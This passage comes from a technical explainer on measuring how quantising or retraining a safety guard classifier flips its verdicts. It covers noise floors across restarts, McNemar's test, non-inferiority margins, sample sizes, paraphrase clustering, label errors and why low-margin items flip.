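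The restart floor did not rise consistently as the number of bits fell. It went from 0 to 5 to 20 answers on the 9B model, but from 4 to 0 to 22 on the 27B model. Blagojevich and Sunderland then started two of the 27B builds a third time. The third NVFP4 server differed from the first on 22 answers but from the second on only 4. The first server had compiled its program from scratch and processed longer test files, and either difference might explain the gap. A single restart could therefore have given a floor of either 4 or 22.

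The study covers two models from one family, on one device with fairly new low-precision kernels, and most builds were restarted only once. The vLLM servers also handled 16 requests at a time, so their restart figures include some variation from batching. Unmodified models may change more of their verdicts on other setups. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite work by Li and colleagues in which increasing the number of simultaneous users from one to 64 changed up to 3.2% of a model's answers in vLLM.

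A guard's floor, the share of its verdicts that flip between runs of the same model, could be higher or lower than the floor on these test questions. It is probably lower if most messages are plainly harmless. But even a floor of 0.5% would be large for a guard that flags only 1% of messages.

### Flips for better and for worse

Blagojevich and Sunderland also ran each quantised build on all 31,275 test questions and checked whether each changed answer had become right or wrong.

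| Model and build | Flips | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, Q8_0 | 183 | 83 | 82 | 18 | −1 |
| 9B, FP8 | 374 | 193 | 129 | 52 | −64 |
| 9B, Q4_K_M | 1,108 | 527 | 413 | 168 | −114 |
| 9B, NVFP4 | 1,426 | 769 | 472 | 185 | −297 |
| 27B, Q8_0 | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| 27B, FP8 | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 |
| 27B, Q4_K_M | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
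| 27B, NVFP4 | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

The 27B model's Q4_K_M build changed 3.2% of all answers but gave only six fewer correct answers than the original. The two NVFP4 builds changed more answers, and a much larger share of their changes introduced errors.

These counts include the effect of an engine change, because the original ran in transformers and the quantised builds did not. For the 27B model, moving the original to llama.cpp flipped 156 answers and lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, the same as the total loss for the Q4_K_M build. The net change of six is therefore not evidence that quantisation made the model less accurate. But the 436 new errors are far more than the engine change alone could have caused.

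### Why the floor cannot simply be subtracted

Since the engine change flips 156 answers, it is tempting to conclude that quantisation flips the other 844. But flips from two sources don't add up. On the 9B model, moving from transformers to vLLM flipped 8 of the 2,400 answers, and quantising to FP8 within vLLM flipped 51. Doing both flipped 47, not 59. Some answers that changed with the engine changed back with quantisation. For a guard with two verdicts,

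flips from both changes = flips from the first + flips from the second − 2 × items that both changes flip.

The overlap can be large because both kinds of change mostly affect items whose scores are close to the threshold. For example, the first and second NVFP4 servers for the 27B model gave different answers to 22 questions, but the first differed from the original on 137 and the second on 139, so the restart had mostly replaced some flips with others. Subtracting 22 from 137 would remove flips that another restart would have replaced.

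A short calculation shows what the subtraction would measure. Suppose that, over many runs, the original guard flags a certain message with probability p and the modified guard flags it with probability q, and that the noise in each run is independent. Then

- one run of each guard gives different verdicts with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p),
- two runs of the original differ with probability 2p(1 − p),
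- two runs of the modified guard differ with probability 2q(1 − q).

Subtracting the average of the two floors from the churn leaves (p − q)². If the original guard flags the message in 50% of runs and the modified guard flags it in 30%, churn on that message is 50% and the average floor is 46%. The remaining 4 points greatly understate the 20-point fall in the chance of a flag.

The direction of the flips is easier to interpret than total churn. A toward-safe flip has probability p(1 − q) and a toward-unsafe flip has probability q(1 − p), so the difference between them is p − q, which here is the full 20 points. Noise makes the observed difference less certain but doesn't shift it on average. The noise in total churn doesn't cancel, so a report should give the floor beside it without adjusting either number.

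### Why a retrained model needs a different floor

Restarting a model doesn't change its weights, so a restart can only reveal noise from running the model. Retraining produces new weights, which are also affected by chance. To measure how much of the churn comes from chance in training, a team has to retrain the old version using the same method and count the verdicts that differ between the copies.

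Bhojanapalli and colleagues found 8% churn between copies of their image classifiers retrained on small photographs. Giving the copies the same starting weights lowered churn to just under 6%, while fixing only the order of the training examples made almost no difference. With both fixed, churn was zero on CPUs but 3.7% on GPUs, where rounding differences made the weights diverge within the first 100 training steps. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites studies in which such implementation noise caused about as much variation as a new random seed, so fixing the seed is not enough to make two training runs comparable.

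New training data adds another source of variation. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* measured it on nine chemical datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten classifiers, each on a different random sample drawn with replacement from the same pool, and compared all 45 pairs. On average, a pair differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points in accuracy but disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8% of the test molecules, depending on the dataset. Averaging the predictions of several networks trained on the same sample from different starting points did not reliably reduce this churn, but averaging five networks trained on different samples cut it by 40 to 54%. Repeating the training with new seeds alone would therefore probably give too low a floor for an update that also brings new data. The training sets had only 304 to 4,658 molecules, so these percentages may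 not carry over to guards.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues used data on income, credit and home loans to test whether disagreement among similarly accurate models predicts which cases a later update will change. Adding the last 5% of the training data flipped 0.7 to 2.9% of the predictions of their standard neural networks, and doubling the data flipped 4.2 to 5.8%. Models of similar accuracy had already disagreed on 73 to 85% of the cases that changed in the small update, and on 47 to 68% of those that changed in the large one.

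The right baseline for churn depends on what the team changed. For a quantised guard, it is the churn between restarts. For a guard retrained on the same data with new settings, it is the churn between copies that differ only in their seed. If the update adds data, the copies should also differ in their training samples. Suppose churn after an update is 6%, and copies trained by the old method also disagree on 6% of items. Total churn is then no evidence that the update did more than ordinary retraining would have, although the flips may still be more one-sided.

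### Measuring and reporting the floor

For a quantised guard, the comparison could run as follows.

1. Run the original and the modified guard in the same engine, on the same hardware, with the same batch settings and the same parser. Record which kernels ran.
2. Restart each build at least twice and run it again on the same items. The original's floor is a poor substitute for the modified guard's, as the NVFP4 builds show. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend reporting the pair of runs with the most flips.
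3. Count the floor flips in each direction. If the items have labels, also count new misses, recovered catches, new false alarms and cleared false alarms between the repeated runs.
4. Report these counts beside the same counts for the modification.

Two restarts of the same build are interchangeable, so about half of the flips between them should go each way. If 18 out of 20 go toward safe, the imbalance probably isn't due to chance, and the runs may differ in their kernels or in the number of unreadable outputs. Flips from an engine change need not balance, because one engine may produce slightly higher scores than another. That is a good reason to keep the engine the same, since extra flips toward safe caused by the engine could be mistaken for a weaker guard.

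The floor may be above zero even when a test finds no flips. With no flips in 2,400 items, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.15%. With no flips among the 1,000 harmful items in the running example, it is 0.37%, or almost four items. That is small compared with the 60 new misses, but it would matter if there were only five new misses.

The team also has to decide which conditions to reproduce. Processing one message at a time removes the noise from batching and so isolates the effect of quantisation best, while production settings give a better estimate of what users will notice. Running both is practical, since each of Blagojevich and Sunderland's repeats took only 2,400 extra answers. If too many verdicts change under production settings even when the model has not been modified, the team can use kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch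 size. Kasa and colleagues found that these kernels made large batches take about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long.

Some reports express the effect of a modification as a multiple of the floor, but this ratio depends heavily on the choice of floor. Blagojevich and Sunderland's FP8 build of the 9B model flipped 51 answers. That is 2.6 times the largest floor they measured on that model, which came from restarting a different build, and 10.2 times the floor from restarting the FP8 build itself. Restarting the original flipped no answers, so there is no ratio for that floor. On the full set of 31,275 questions, the FP8 build flipped 5.0 times as many answers as an engine change did. A report that gives such a ratio should name the source of the floor and include both counts.

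## How can one test whether flips lean one way?

In the running example, 80 verdicts on harmful items flip, of which 60 are new misses and 20 are recovered catches. Two equally good guards would rarely split their flips exactly evenly, so a small lean is weak evidence of a real difference. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, treats each flip as a fair coin toss and gives the probability that chance alone would produce a lean at least as large as the one observed.

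### Why both guards must judge the same items

Suppose a team tested the original guard on 1,000 harmful messages and the modified guard on a different 1,000, and found miss rates of 10% and 14%. Part of the gap might be due to the second set being harder. The 95% confidence interval for the rise (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) would run from 1.2 to 6.8 percentage points. If both guards instead judged the same 1,000 messages and 80 verdicts flipped, the interval would narrow to between 2.3 and 5.7 points. To match that precision with separate messages, the team would need about 2,700 for each guard.

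The more often the two models agree, the more pairing helps. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply McNemar's test to compressed language models. In their example, a model answers half its questions correctly, and compression flips 10% of the results. Treating the two accuracies as independent would overstate the uncertainty of their difference by a factor of about 2.2, so a real loss could be mistaken for noise. According to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), Dietterich recommended McNemar's test in 1998 over a test that compares two separate proportions.

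Only flips carry information about direction. If the modification made no systematic difference, swapping the names "original" and "modified" on any item would give an equally likely result. The swap reverses a flip but does not change an agreement. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses the same test for matched-pair experiments, where only pairs with different outcomes affect the result.

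### The coin-toss calculation

Let n be the number of flips and k the smaller of the two directional counts. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the probability of exactly i flips in a given direction is C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Adding up the results at least as lopsided as the observed one, and doubling to allow for a lean in either direction, gives

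p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ.

If the two counts are equal, p is 1. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks. A new method solves 8 tasks that the old one failed and fails 1 that the old one solved. The other 11 tasks don't enter the calculation, so p = 2 × (1 + 9) / 512 = 0.039. With fewer than six flips, the test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level, because even five flips in the same direction give p = 0.0625.

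Kübler and colleagues do not double the p-value because they want to detect only losses. This makes the test more sensitive, but it is valid only if the team chose the direction before seeing the data.

The exact test is also cautious, because counts are whole numbers and the smallest lean that reaches significance usually has a p-value well below 0.05. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from p. In one example, a treatment helped 16 patients and 6 got worse. The exact test gives 0.053 and mid-p gives 0.035. Mid-p doesn't guarantee that the rate of false findings stays below 5%, but it stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios the researchers checked, each with up to 100 pairs. The choice makes no practical difference for the running example. A team that expects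 few flips should choose the version in advance.

### Four tests of the same two guards

The test works for any outcome that has two directions. The running example allows at least four versions.

| Outcome tested | Flips each way | p |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, all items | 110 negative, 110 positive | 1 |
| Verdict, all items | 150 toward safe, 70 toward unsafe | 0.00000007 |
| Verdict, harmful items only | 60 new misses, 20 recovered catches | 0.00001 |
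| Verdict, harmless items only | 50 new false alarms, 90 cleared false alarms | 0.0009 |

The correctness test, which checks only for a change in accuracy, detects none. The test on all verdicts detects the lean toward safe, and the separate tests show that the rise in misses and the fall in false alarms are both unlikely to be due to chance.

The test on all verdicts can also fail. Suppose a modified guard had the same 60 new misses and 20 recovered catches, but 70 new false alarms and 30 cleared ones. It would be worse on both harmful and harmless items, yet 90 verdicts would have moved toward safe and 90 toward unsafe, so the verdict test would give p = 1. The correctness test would detect the damage, with 130 negative flips against 50 positive ones. Testing harmful and harmless items separately detects the problem in both cases, which is a good reason to make new misses against recovered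 catches the main test for a safety classifier.

The amount of churn is a poor indicator of whether it leans one way. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions with several kinds of 8-bit rounding. One kind changed 8.7% of the answers between right and wrong, almost equally often in each direction (one-sided p = 0.60). Another, which rounded the stored results of earlier computations, changed 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, or about 1,240 new errors against 1,040 corrections (p = 0.00002). A rule that flagged any model with 5% or more flips would have flagged both. Rerunning the unmodified model, or changing its engine or hardware, flipped 1.3 to 2.8% of answers, with no sign of a lean.

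### How large is the lean?

A small p-value shows that chance is an unlikely explanation, but not how much worse the guard has become. For that, the team can calculate an interval for the change in the miss rate. Let b be the number of new misses, c the number of recovered catches and N the number of harmful items. Then

change in miss rate = (b − c) / N,

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² / N] / N,

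and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the change. With b = 60, c = 20 and N = 1,000, the standard error is 0.885 points and the interval runs from 2.3 to 5.7 points. The same formula applied to the harmless items puts the fall in the false-alarm rate between 0.19 and 0.70 points.

This formula is an approximation that works poorly with only a few flips. With none, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the team had proved that the guards never differ. An exact bound comes from asking how high the true flip rate r could be without making the result too surprising. The probability of no flips in N items is (1 − r)ᴺ, which falls to 2.5% when

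r = 1 − 0.025^(1/N), or about 3.7 / N.

This gives the upper limit of 0.15% for Blagojevich and Sunderland's restarts, which produced no flips in 2,400 answers. Khan and Tiwari found no changes in 2,294 decisions when they reran their uncompressed classifier with different batch sizes, and they give an upper limit of 0.17%, using a slightly different formula.

If only 240 of 2,400 test messages are harmful, the limit for harmful messages is 1.5%, and all of those changes could be misses.

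### Why a non-significant result doesn't show that two guards are equivalent

If the team had tested only 100 harmful messages and found 6 new misses and 2 recovered catches, the miss rate would have risen by the same 4 points, but p would be 0.29. The interval would run from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 9.5 points, so the modified guard might be slightly better or might miss almost twice as many harmful messages as before. Reporting only "no significant difference" would hide the possible increase, which a small test is less likely to detect.

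To show that a guard is not meaningfully worse, the team has to reverse the burden of proof. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the modified guard is worse by at least a fixed margin, and the data have to rule that out. The procedure is short:

1. Before the comparison, choose the largest rise in the miss rate that would be acceptable, for example one percentage point.
2. Run both guards on the same harmful items and calculate the interval for the change.
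3. Accept the modified guard only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

With a 95% interval, a guard whose miss rate has risen by exactly the margin has about a 2.5% chance of passing. The table below applies a one-point margin to the running example and three invented results.

| Harmful items | New misses | Recovered catches | p | Change in miss rate, with 95% interval (points) | Within the margin? |
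|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 20 | 0.00001 | 4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) | No |
| 1,000 | 22 | 18 | 0.64 | 0.4 (−0.8 to 1.6) | Unresolved |
| 3,000 | 22 | 18 | 0.64 | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.5) | Yes |
| 10,000 | 60 | 30 | 0.002 | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) | Yes |

The middle two rows have the same flips and the same p-value, but only the larger test rules out a rise of one point. Items on which the guards agree don't show which way the flips lean, but they affect how large the change can be. In the last row, the guard has almost certainly become worse, but by an amount the team had decided to accept.

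Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, applies this reasoning to methods for choosing which video frames an AI model sees. On 900 questions, one method scored 1.2 points higher than evenly spaced frames (p = 0.45, interval −1.7 to 4.1). Lin concludes that the two are equivalent to within 5 points but not to within 3. Lin based the 5-point margin on the largest gains claimed in earlier papers and acknowledges that it is a choice. For a guard, the margin should depend on how many extra misses the operator can tolerate. A 5-point margin would be far too generous if the original guard misses only 10%.

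Large tests can put tight limits on the change in accuracy. On Blagojevich and Sunderland's full set of 31,275 questions, the change for the 27B model's Q4_K_M build lies between a loss of 0.20 points and a gain of 0.16. That is good evidence that accuracy is nearly the same, but not that a guard's miss rate is, because the miss rate has its own flips and margin.

### How many items does the test need?

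The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Let q be the true share of flips that go in the more common direction. For 80% power at the 5% level, the normal approximation gives

flips needed = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]².

A 3-to-1 lean, as in the running example, means q = 0.75 and requires about 29 flips. Dividing that number by the expected flip rate among harmful items gives the size of the test set.

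| Lean | Flips needed | Harmful items if 8% flip | Harmful items if 1% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 29 | 360 | 2,900 |
| 2 to 1 | 69 | 860 | 6,900 |
| 3 to 2 | 194 | 2,400 | 19,400 |

These figures are slightly optimistic for the exact test. With 29 flips, a split must be at least 21 to 8 to be significant under that test, which gives it only 71% power against a 3-to-1 lean. The mid-p version also counts 20 to 9 as significant and has 83% power. A team that uses the exact test should aim for about 35 flips.

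Planning also requires an estimate of the flip rate, and a small pilot may give a bad one. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe FairMedAgent, software that checks whether an AI system's medical decisions change when only the patient's described race, sex or similar attributes change. They wanted enough cases to expect 25 flips. They estimated that they would need 184 cases based on a trial with 4, but 289 based on a trial with 16. Lin found that estimates of the effect itself were just as unstable. The sign of the difference reversed in 35.8% of random draws of 200 questions from the 900.

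A non-inferiority test needs a different calculation. If the two miss rates are truly equal, 80% power requires about

harmful items = 7.85 × flip rate / margin².

Ruling out a rise in the miss rate of more than one percentage point takes about 6,300 harmful items if 8% flip, but only about 800 if 1% flip. Having fewer flips makes it harder to detect whether flips lean one way but easier to rule out a large rise in the miss rate.

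Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing test items that are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times with random sampling on about 12,000 exam questions and found that 5,604 always gave the same result. Removing those questions nearly halved the test but kept 86% of the flips caused by one kind of compression and 89% of those caused by another. The shorter test is suitable for checking whether flips lean one way, but it exaggerates the change in the error rate, so a margin chosen for the full set no longer applies.

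### Opposite effects that cancel

A test that pools all harmful items can miss damage in one group if another group improves. Suppose a guard has 30 new misses and 10 recovered catches in French, and 10 new misses and 30 recovered catches in German. Tested separately, each language gives p = 0.002, but pooling them gives 40 new misses and 40 recovered catches, so p = 1.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation with 300 cases and 2,000 repetitions. In one version, a change in the patient's description raised the probability of a decision by 10 percentage points in every case. In another, it raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it by the same amount in the other half. The flip rates were nearly the same, at 12.2% and 11.7%, but the exact test showed a significant lean in 94.4% of simulations of the first version and only 5.2% of the second. Comparing churn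 with the noise floor might reveal the change in the second version, but no test of the overall lean could.

The remedy is to test the groups separately and correct for the false findings that many tests produce. Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer*, ran 252 exact McNemar tests of whether different prompts changed the accuracy of code written by language models. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, and no result remained significant. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. If only one of the 252 results is to be significant, its p-value must be below 0.0002, which requires at least 14 flips even if they all go the same way.

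Kübler and colleagues offer a compromise that tests only whether the most lopsided group is more lopsided than chance would explain. They simulate coin tosses for every group, record the largest lean, and repeat this many times. One 8-bit model showed no significant loss when they pooled six benchmarks (p = 0.21), but it did on this test (p = 0.014). Their full method runs three tests and reports a loss if any is significant, which could raise the false-alarm risk to 15%. The 8-bit model's result on this test would still be significant at a stricter threshold of 0.05 / 3. A team comparing guards could run this test across languages or categories of harm, alongside its main test on all harmful items.

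### Near-duplicate items

The coin-toss calculation assumes that flips are independent. Safety test sets often break this assumption, because their makers may write one attack and then rephrase it several times. Suppose the running example's harmful items are groups of four paraphrases that always flip together. The 60 new misses and 20 recovered catches then count as only 15 and 5 independent flips, and p rises from 0.00001 to 0.04. The interval for the rise in the miss rate widens to between 0.5 and 7.5 points.

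A clustered bootstrap gives an interval that allows for related items. The team draws whole groups of related items at random, with replacement, until it has as many groups as before. It recalculates the change in the miss rate, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Lin used this method because the test asked three questions about each video. The standard error grew by at most 2%. Paraphrases of one attack are probably much more alike than different questions about one video, so the correction is likely to matter more for guards.

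### Wrong labels

A wrong label puts a flip in the wrong class but doesn't change the flip's direction. If a harmful message is labeled "harmless", a guard that newly catches it appears to raise a new false alarm, and a guard that newly misses it appears to clear one.

Suppose all 20 recovered catches in the running example are mislabelled as harmless. The harmful items then show 60 new misses and no recovered catches, so the miss rate seems to rise by 6.1 points instead of 4. The harmless items show 70 new false alarms and 90 cleared ones, and the fall in false alarms is no longer significant (p = 0.13). Such mislabelling could easily happen if the modified guard recognises a kind of attack that the labellers overlooked. The test on all verdicts still compares 150 flips one way with 70 the other, because it doesn't use labels.

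Even a low rate of labeling errors can matter when harmless items are much more common than harmful ones. If 1% of the 9,000 harmless items are labeled "harmful", they add 90 items to a class of about 1,000. The errors may also be concentrated among the flips, since messages that are hard for a guard to classify are often hard for people too. Errors can also be uneven across datasets. In Lin's check of an automatic grader, a person who could not see the grader's decisions disagreed with 9 out of 150, and all 9 came from a dataset that supplied only 60 of the 150.

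For the running example, the best use of extra labelling effort is to have two people relabel the 220 flipped items without knowing which guard gave which verdict. If they knew, they might favour the newer guard's answer.

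## Why does quantisation flip some verdicts and not others?

Quantisation changes almost every score slightly, but a verdict flips only if the score crosses the threshold. The messages most likely to flip are therefore those that scored close to the threshold before quantisation, so the 220 that flip in the running example are probably not a random sample of the 10,000.

### From a rounded weight to a changed verdict

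A guard's score is easier to analyse as log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability that the guard gives to "unsafe". Log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5, 1.386 when p is 0.8 and −1.386 when p is 0.2.

A tiny hypothetical guard computes log-odds by multiplying three features of a message by the weights 0.34, −0.56 and −0.08 and adding the results. Quantisation rounds the weights to the nearest tenth, giving 0.3, −0.6 and −0.1. The threshold is a probability of 0.5, which is zero in log-odds.

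| Message | Features | Original log-odds | Log-odds after rounding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 1 | 0.04 | −0.10 | Unsafe, then safe |
| B | 2, −1, 1 | 1.16 | 1.10 | Unsafe both times |

The rounding errors in the weights are the same for both messages, but each message's features multiply those errors differently, so A's score falls by 0.14 and B's by 0.06. A's verdict flips because its score started only 0.04 above the threshold. B's verdict would not have changed even if its score had also fallen by 0.14.

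A real guard has billions of weights in many layers, and each layer passes on the errors of the layers before it and adds its own. The size of the errors depends on the spacing of the grid to which the software rounds, and one unusually large weight forces a wide spacing on every weight that shares its grid. The number of bits alone is therefore a poor guide to churn. When Khan and Tiwari rounded Laya's weights to 4 bits, using one grid for each weight matrix changed 76% of decisions. Using a separate grid for each channel of the matrix cut this to 9.6%, and using one for each group of 32 weights cut it to 5.5%.

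Quantisation can't flip a verdict whose margin is wide enough. Rodolà (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, shows that a model's top answer is certain to stay the same only if its lead over the runner-up exceeds twice the largest rounding error, because the top score can fall by the full error while the runner-up's score rises by the same amount. A guard that compares a single score with a fixed threshold needs only half that margin, because the threshold doesn't move.

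Training gives most classifiers wide margins by pushing the correct class away from the others. Nothing similar separates a search engine's best result from its second best. Rodolà found that quantised models changed 14 to 46% of top search results despite keeping their classification accuracy.

### The additive-noise model

The worst case is too pessimistic for most messages, because errors in different weights partly cancel. When many small errors contribute to a score, their sum roughly follows a normal distribution, an approximation that *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) uses for refusals in chat models. Suppose quantisation adds an error with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each message's log-odds. Then

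P(flip) = Φ(−|margin| / σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Margin | Probability of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5σ | 31% |
| 1σ | 16% |
| 2σ | 2.3% |
| 3σ | 0.1% |

The "noise" here is the variation in quantisation error from one message to another, which is hard to predict. It differs from the run-to-run noise of the noise floor, because a quantised copy makes nearly the same error every time it reads a given message. The probability is therefore the share of messages with a given margin whose verdicts flip.

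Adding up the probabilities gives total churn. If margins are spread evenly near the threshold,

churn ≈ 0.8 × σ × share of messages per unit of log-odds near the threshold.

With 1% of messages in each unit of log-odds and noise of σ = 0.5, churn is about 0.4%. Halving either the noise or the number of messages near the threshold would halve churn. By the same calculation, 98% of flips fall within 2σ of the threshold.

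### A test on reward models

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested this model on reward models, which score an AI system's answers so that other software can pick the better one. The verdict is which of two answers scores higher, and the margin is the difference between their scores. They quantised eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using up to four 4-bit methods, and compared the verdicts on a benchmark of 2,985 pairs, with extra pairs for some settings. They measured σ directly as the standard deviation of the change in margin, rather than fitting it to the flips.

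Between 1.1% and 12.3% of the benchmark verdicts flipped. In each of the 30 combinations of model and method, 88.9% to 100% of flips were within two noise units. Larger models were more stable because fewer of their verdicts were in that range. Under NF4, one of the 4-bit methods, the share of verdicts within two noise units was 24.9% for the smallest model and 7.0% for the largest.

The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 settings. Shewale and colleagues say the excess is typically 20 to 45%, but it looks larger in their stricter test, where they measured σ on half of the benchmark pairs and predicted flips on the other half. In the 16 settings for which they list these results, the predicted flip rate was 1.3 to 2.5 times the observed rate. For one 3-billion-parameter model, the predicted rate was 5.2% and the observed rate was 2.1%.

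The excess in predicted flips is unexplained, but part of it could come from using one noise level, σ, for every item. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and found that their errors tended to be large on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. If 90% of items have a noise level of 0.5 and the other 10% have 2.5, the overall standard deviation is 0.92. With evenly spread margins, however, the number of flips depends on the average noise level, which is 0.70, so a single σ would predict 32% too many flips. About 12% of the flips would also lie more than two overall standard deviations from the threshold, compared with 2% if every item had the same noise level. For the reward models, this share ranges from 0% to 11%. Unequal noise fits the pattern, but nobody has tested this explanation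 on these models.

The formula did worse on three language models that judge pairs by writing "A" or "B", predicting too few flips in two of six settings. In the worst case, it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would flip, but 37.6% did, because many flipped at margins of three to five noise units. Guards that write "safe" or "unsafe" resemble these judges more than they resemble reward models, so a team should not treat the formula as an upper limit on a guard's churn.

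Margins are more useful for finding the items at risk. When we compare a random flipped item with a random unflipped one on the benchmark, the flipped item has the smaller margin 92.7% of the time. Khan and Tiwari report a similar figure, 91%, for Laya after 4-bit rounding in small groups. Neither figure depends on assuming a normal distribution, because any formula in which risk falls as the margin grows ranks the items in the same order.

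Within a single benchmark, counting flips on a labelled sample predicts churn better than the noise formula does. Shewale and colleagues used 200 labelled problems to predict churn on the rest of the same benchmark. The churn rate on the 200 was off by 0.99 percentage points on average, while the formula was off by 2.35. The formula was more accurate when they applied their estimates to a set of maths problems with persuasive wrong solutions. There it was off by 0.59 points and the old churn rate by 3.40, because the new items had different margins. A simple curve fitted to the margins transferred about as well as the formula.

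### Why wrong answers change more often

Dutta and colleagues used margins to explain why quantisation can change many answers without changing accuracy. Random changes would be expected to lower accuracy, because a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer also makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right.

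Quantisation flips wrong answers more often than correct ones because models give wrong answers with smaller margins. The table shows the average margin, which is the difference in probability between a model's first and second choices, on the exam benchmark MMLU, and the share of answers that one 4-bit method changed.

| Model | Margin when right | Margin when wrong | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
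|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.715 | 0.493 | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.720 | 0.435 | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.758 | 0.434 | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi 6B | 0.720 | 0.363 | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi 34B | 0.824 | 0.469 | 6.0% | 19.4% |

Wrong answers changed 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as right ones. When a wrong answer changed, it became right more than a third of the time, because the other options were not equally likely. Together, these effects made flips from wrong to right roughly as common as flips from right to wrong.

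A guard with two verdicts needs a much larger imbalance between the flip rates of its right and wrong verdicts to keep its accuracy unchanged. In the running example, the original guard is right on 9,720 items and wrong on 280, and 110 of each flip, which is 1.1% of its right verdicts and 39% of its wrong ones. The reward models also choose between two options, and for one of them NF4 changed nearly equal numbers of each, with 60 right verdicts (about 2.3%) and 59 wrong ones (about 17%).

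Flips in the two directions need not balance. In all 24 settings for which Shewale and colleagues list both counts, more verdicts went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and 15 of these imbalances remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. A wrong verdict is more likely to flip than a right one, but an accurate model has far fewer wrong verdicts to flip.

### Flips by confidence

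Blagojevich and Sunderland's decision models also flipped mostly on questions where the original model's confidence, the highest probability it gave to any option, was below 0.7. These made up 16.3% of the 31,275 questions for the 9B model and 17.7% for the 27B model.

| Build | Flips on questions below 0.7, 9B model | Flips on questions below 0.7, 27B model | Highest confidence at which a 9B answer flipped |
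|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 100% | 99% | 0.66 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 98% | 97% | 0.87 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 90% | 89% | 0.94 |
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | 86% | 79% | 0.97 |

In the 9B model's NVFP4 build, about 24% of the low-confidence answers flipped, compared with 0.8% of the rest. Some answers flipped even when the original model was at least 90% confident. This happened to 11 of 18,125 such answers in the 9B build and 28 of 19,233 in the 27B model's NVFP4 build.

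Quantisation also flips more verdicts on the kinds of question that tend to produce close scores. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared 8-bit copies of three decision models with their originals on 307,900 decisions. The copies matched the originals on 98.9 to 99.2% of all decisions, but on only 96.6 to 97.1% of those that asked for a rating on a scale, where neighbouring levels often had similar probabilities. A guard that grades messages by severity would probably show a similar drop in agreement.

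Quantisation is also more likely to flip verdicts on unfamiliar inputs. Rounding to 4 bits changed 4.3% of Laya's decisions on familiar kinds of item and 21.4% on the 800 public benchmark questions. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, the 4-bit builds changed 2.0 to 2.6% of answers to requests that fitted none of the listed categories and 0.2% of answers to requests that fitted one. A guard's churn on ordinary messages may therefore understate its churn on new kinds of attack.

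### Sending doubtful items to the full model

If flips are concentrated among doubtful items, a team can run the quantised model first and send only its low-confidence answers to the original. Blagojevich and Sunderland tried this on the 9B model. Sending 17 to 18% of the public questions raised agreement with the original to between 99.5% and 99.7%. On their private business data, they had to send 26 to 30%. Rodolà reports that sending the few low-margin inputs to the full-precision model recovered most of the accuracy lost to quantisation.

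The method saves computing time but no memory, because the original model has to stay available. When the vLLM engine handled one request at a time, the original 9B model took 184 milliseconds per decision and the NVFP4 build took 88. If the original reruns 18% of requests, the average is about 88 + 0.18 × 184 = 121 milliseconds, which is about a third less than using the original alone. In llama.cpp the method saves no time, because the quantised builds were slightly slower than the original.

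For a guard, the team should choose which messages to send to the original model by how close their scores are to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, the guard passes a message that scores 0.89, but a tiny increase in the score would flip the verdict. A rule that sent only messages scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 would miss this one, because 0.89 looks like a confident "unsafe".

### The shrinkage account

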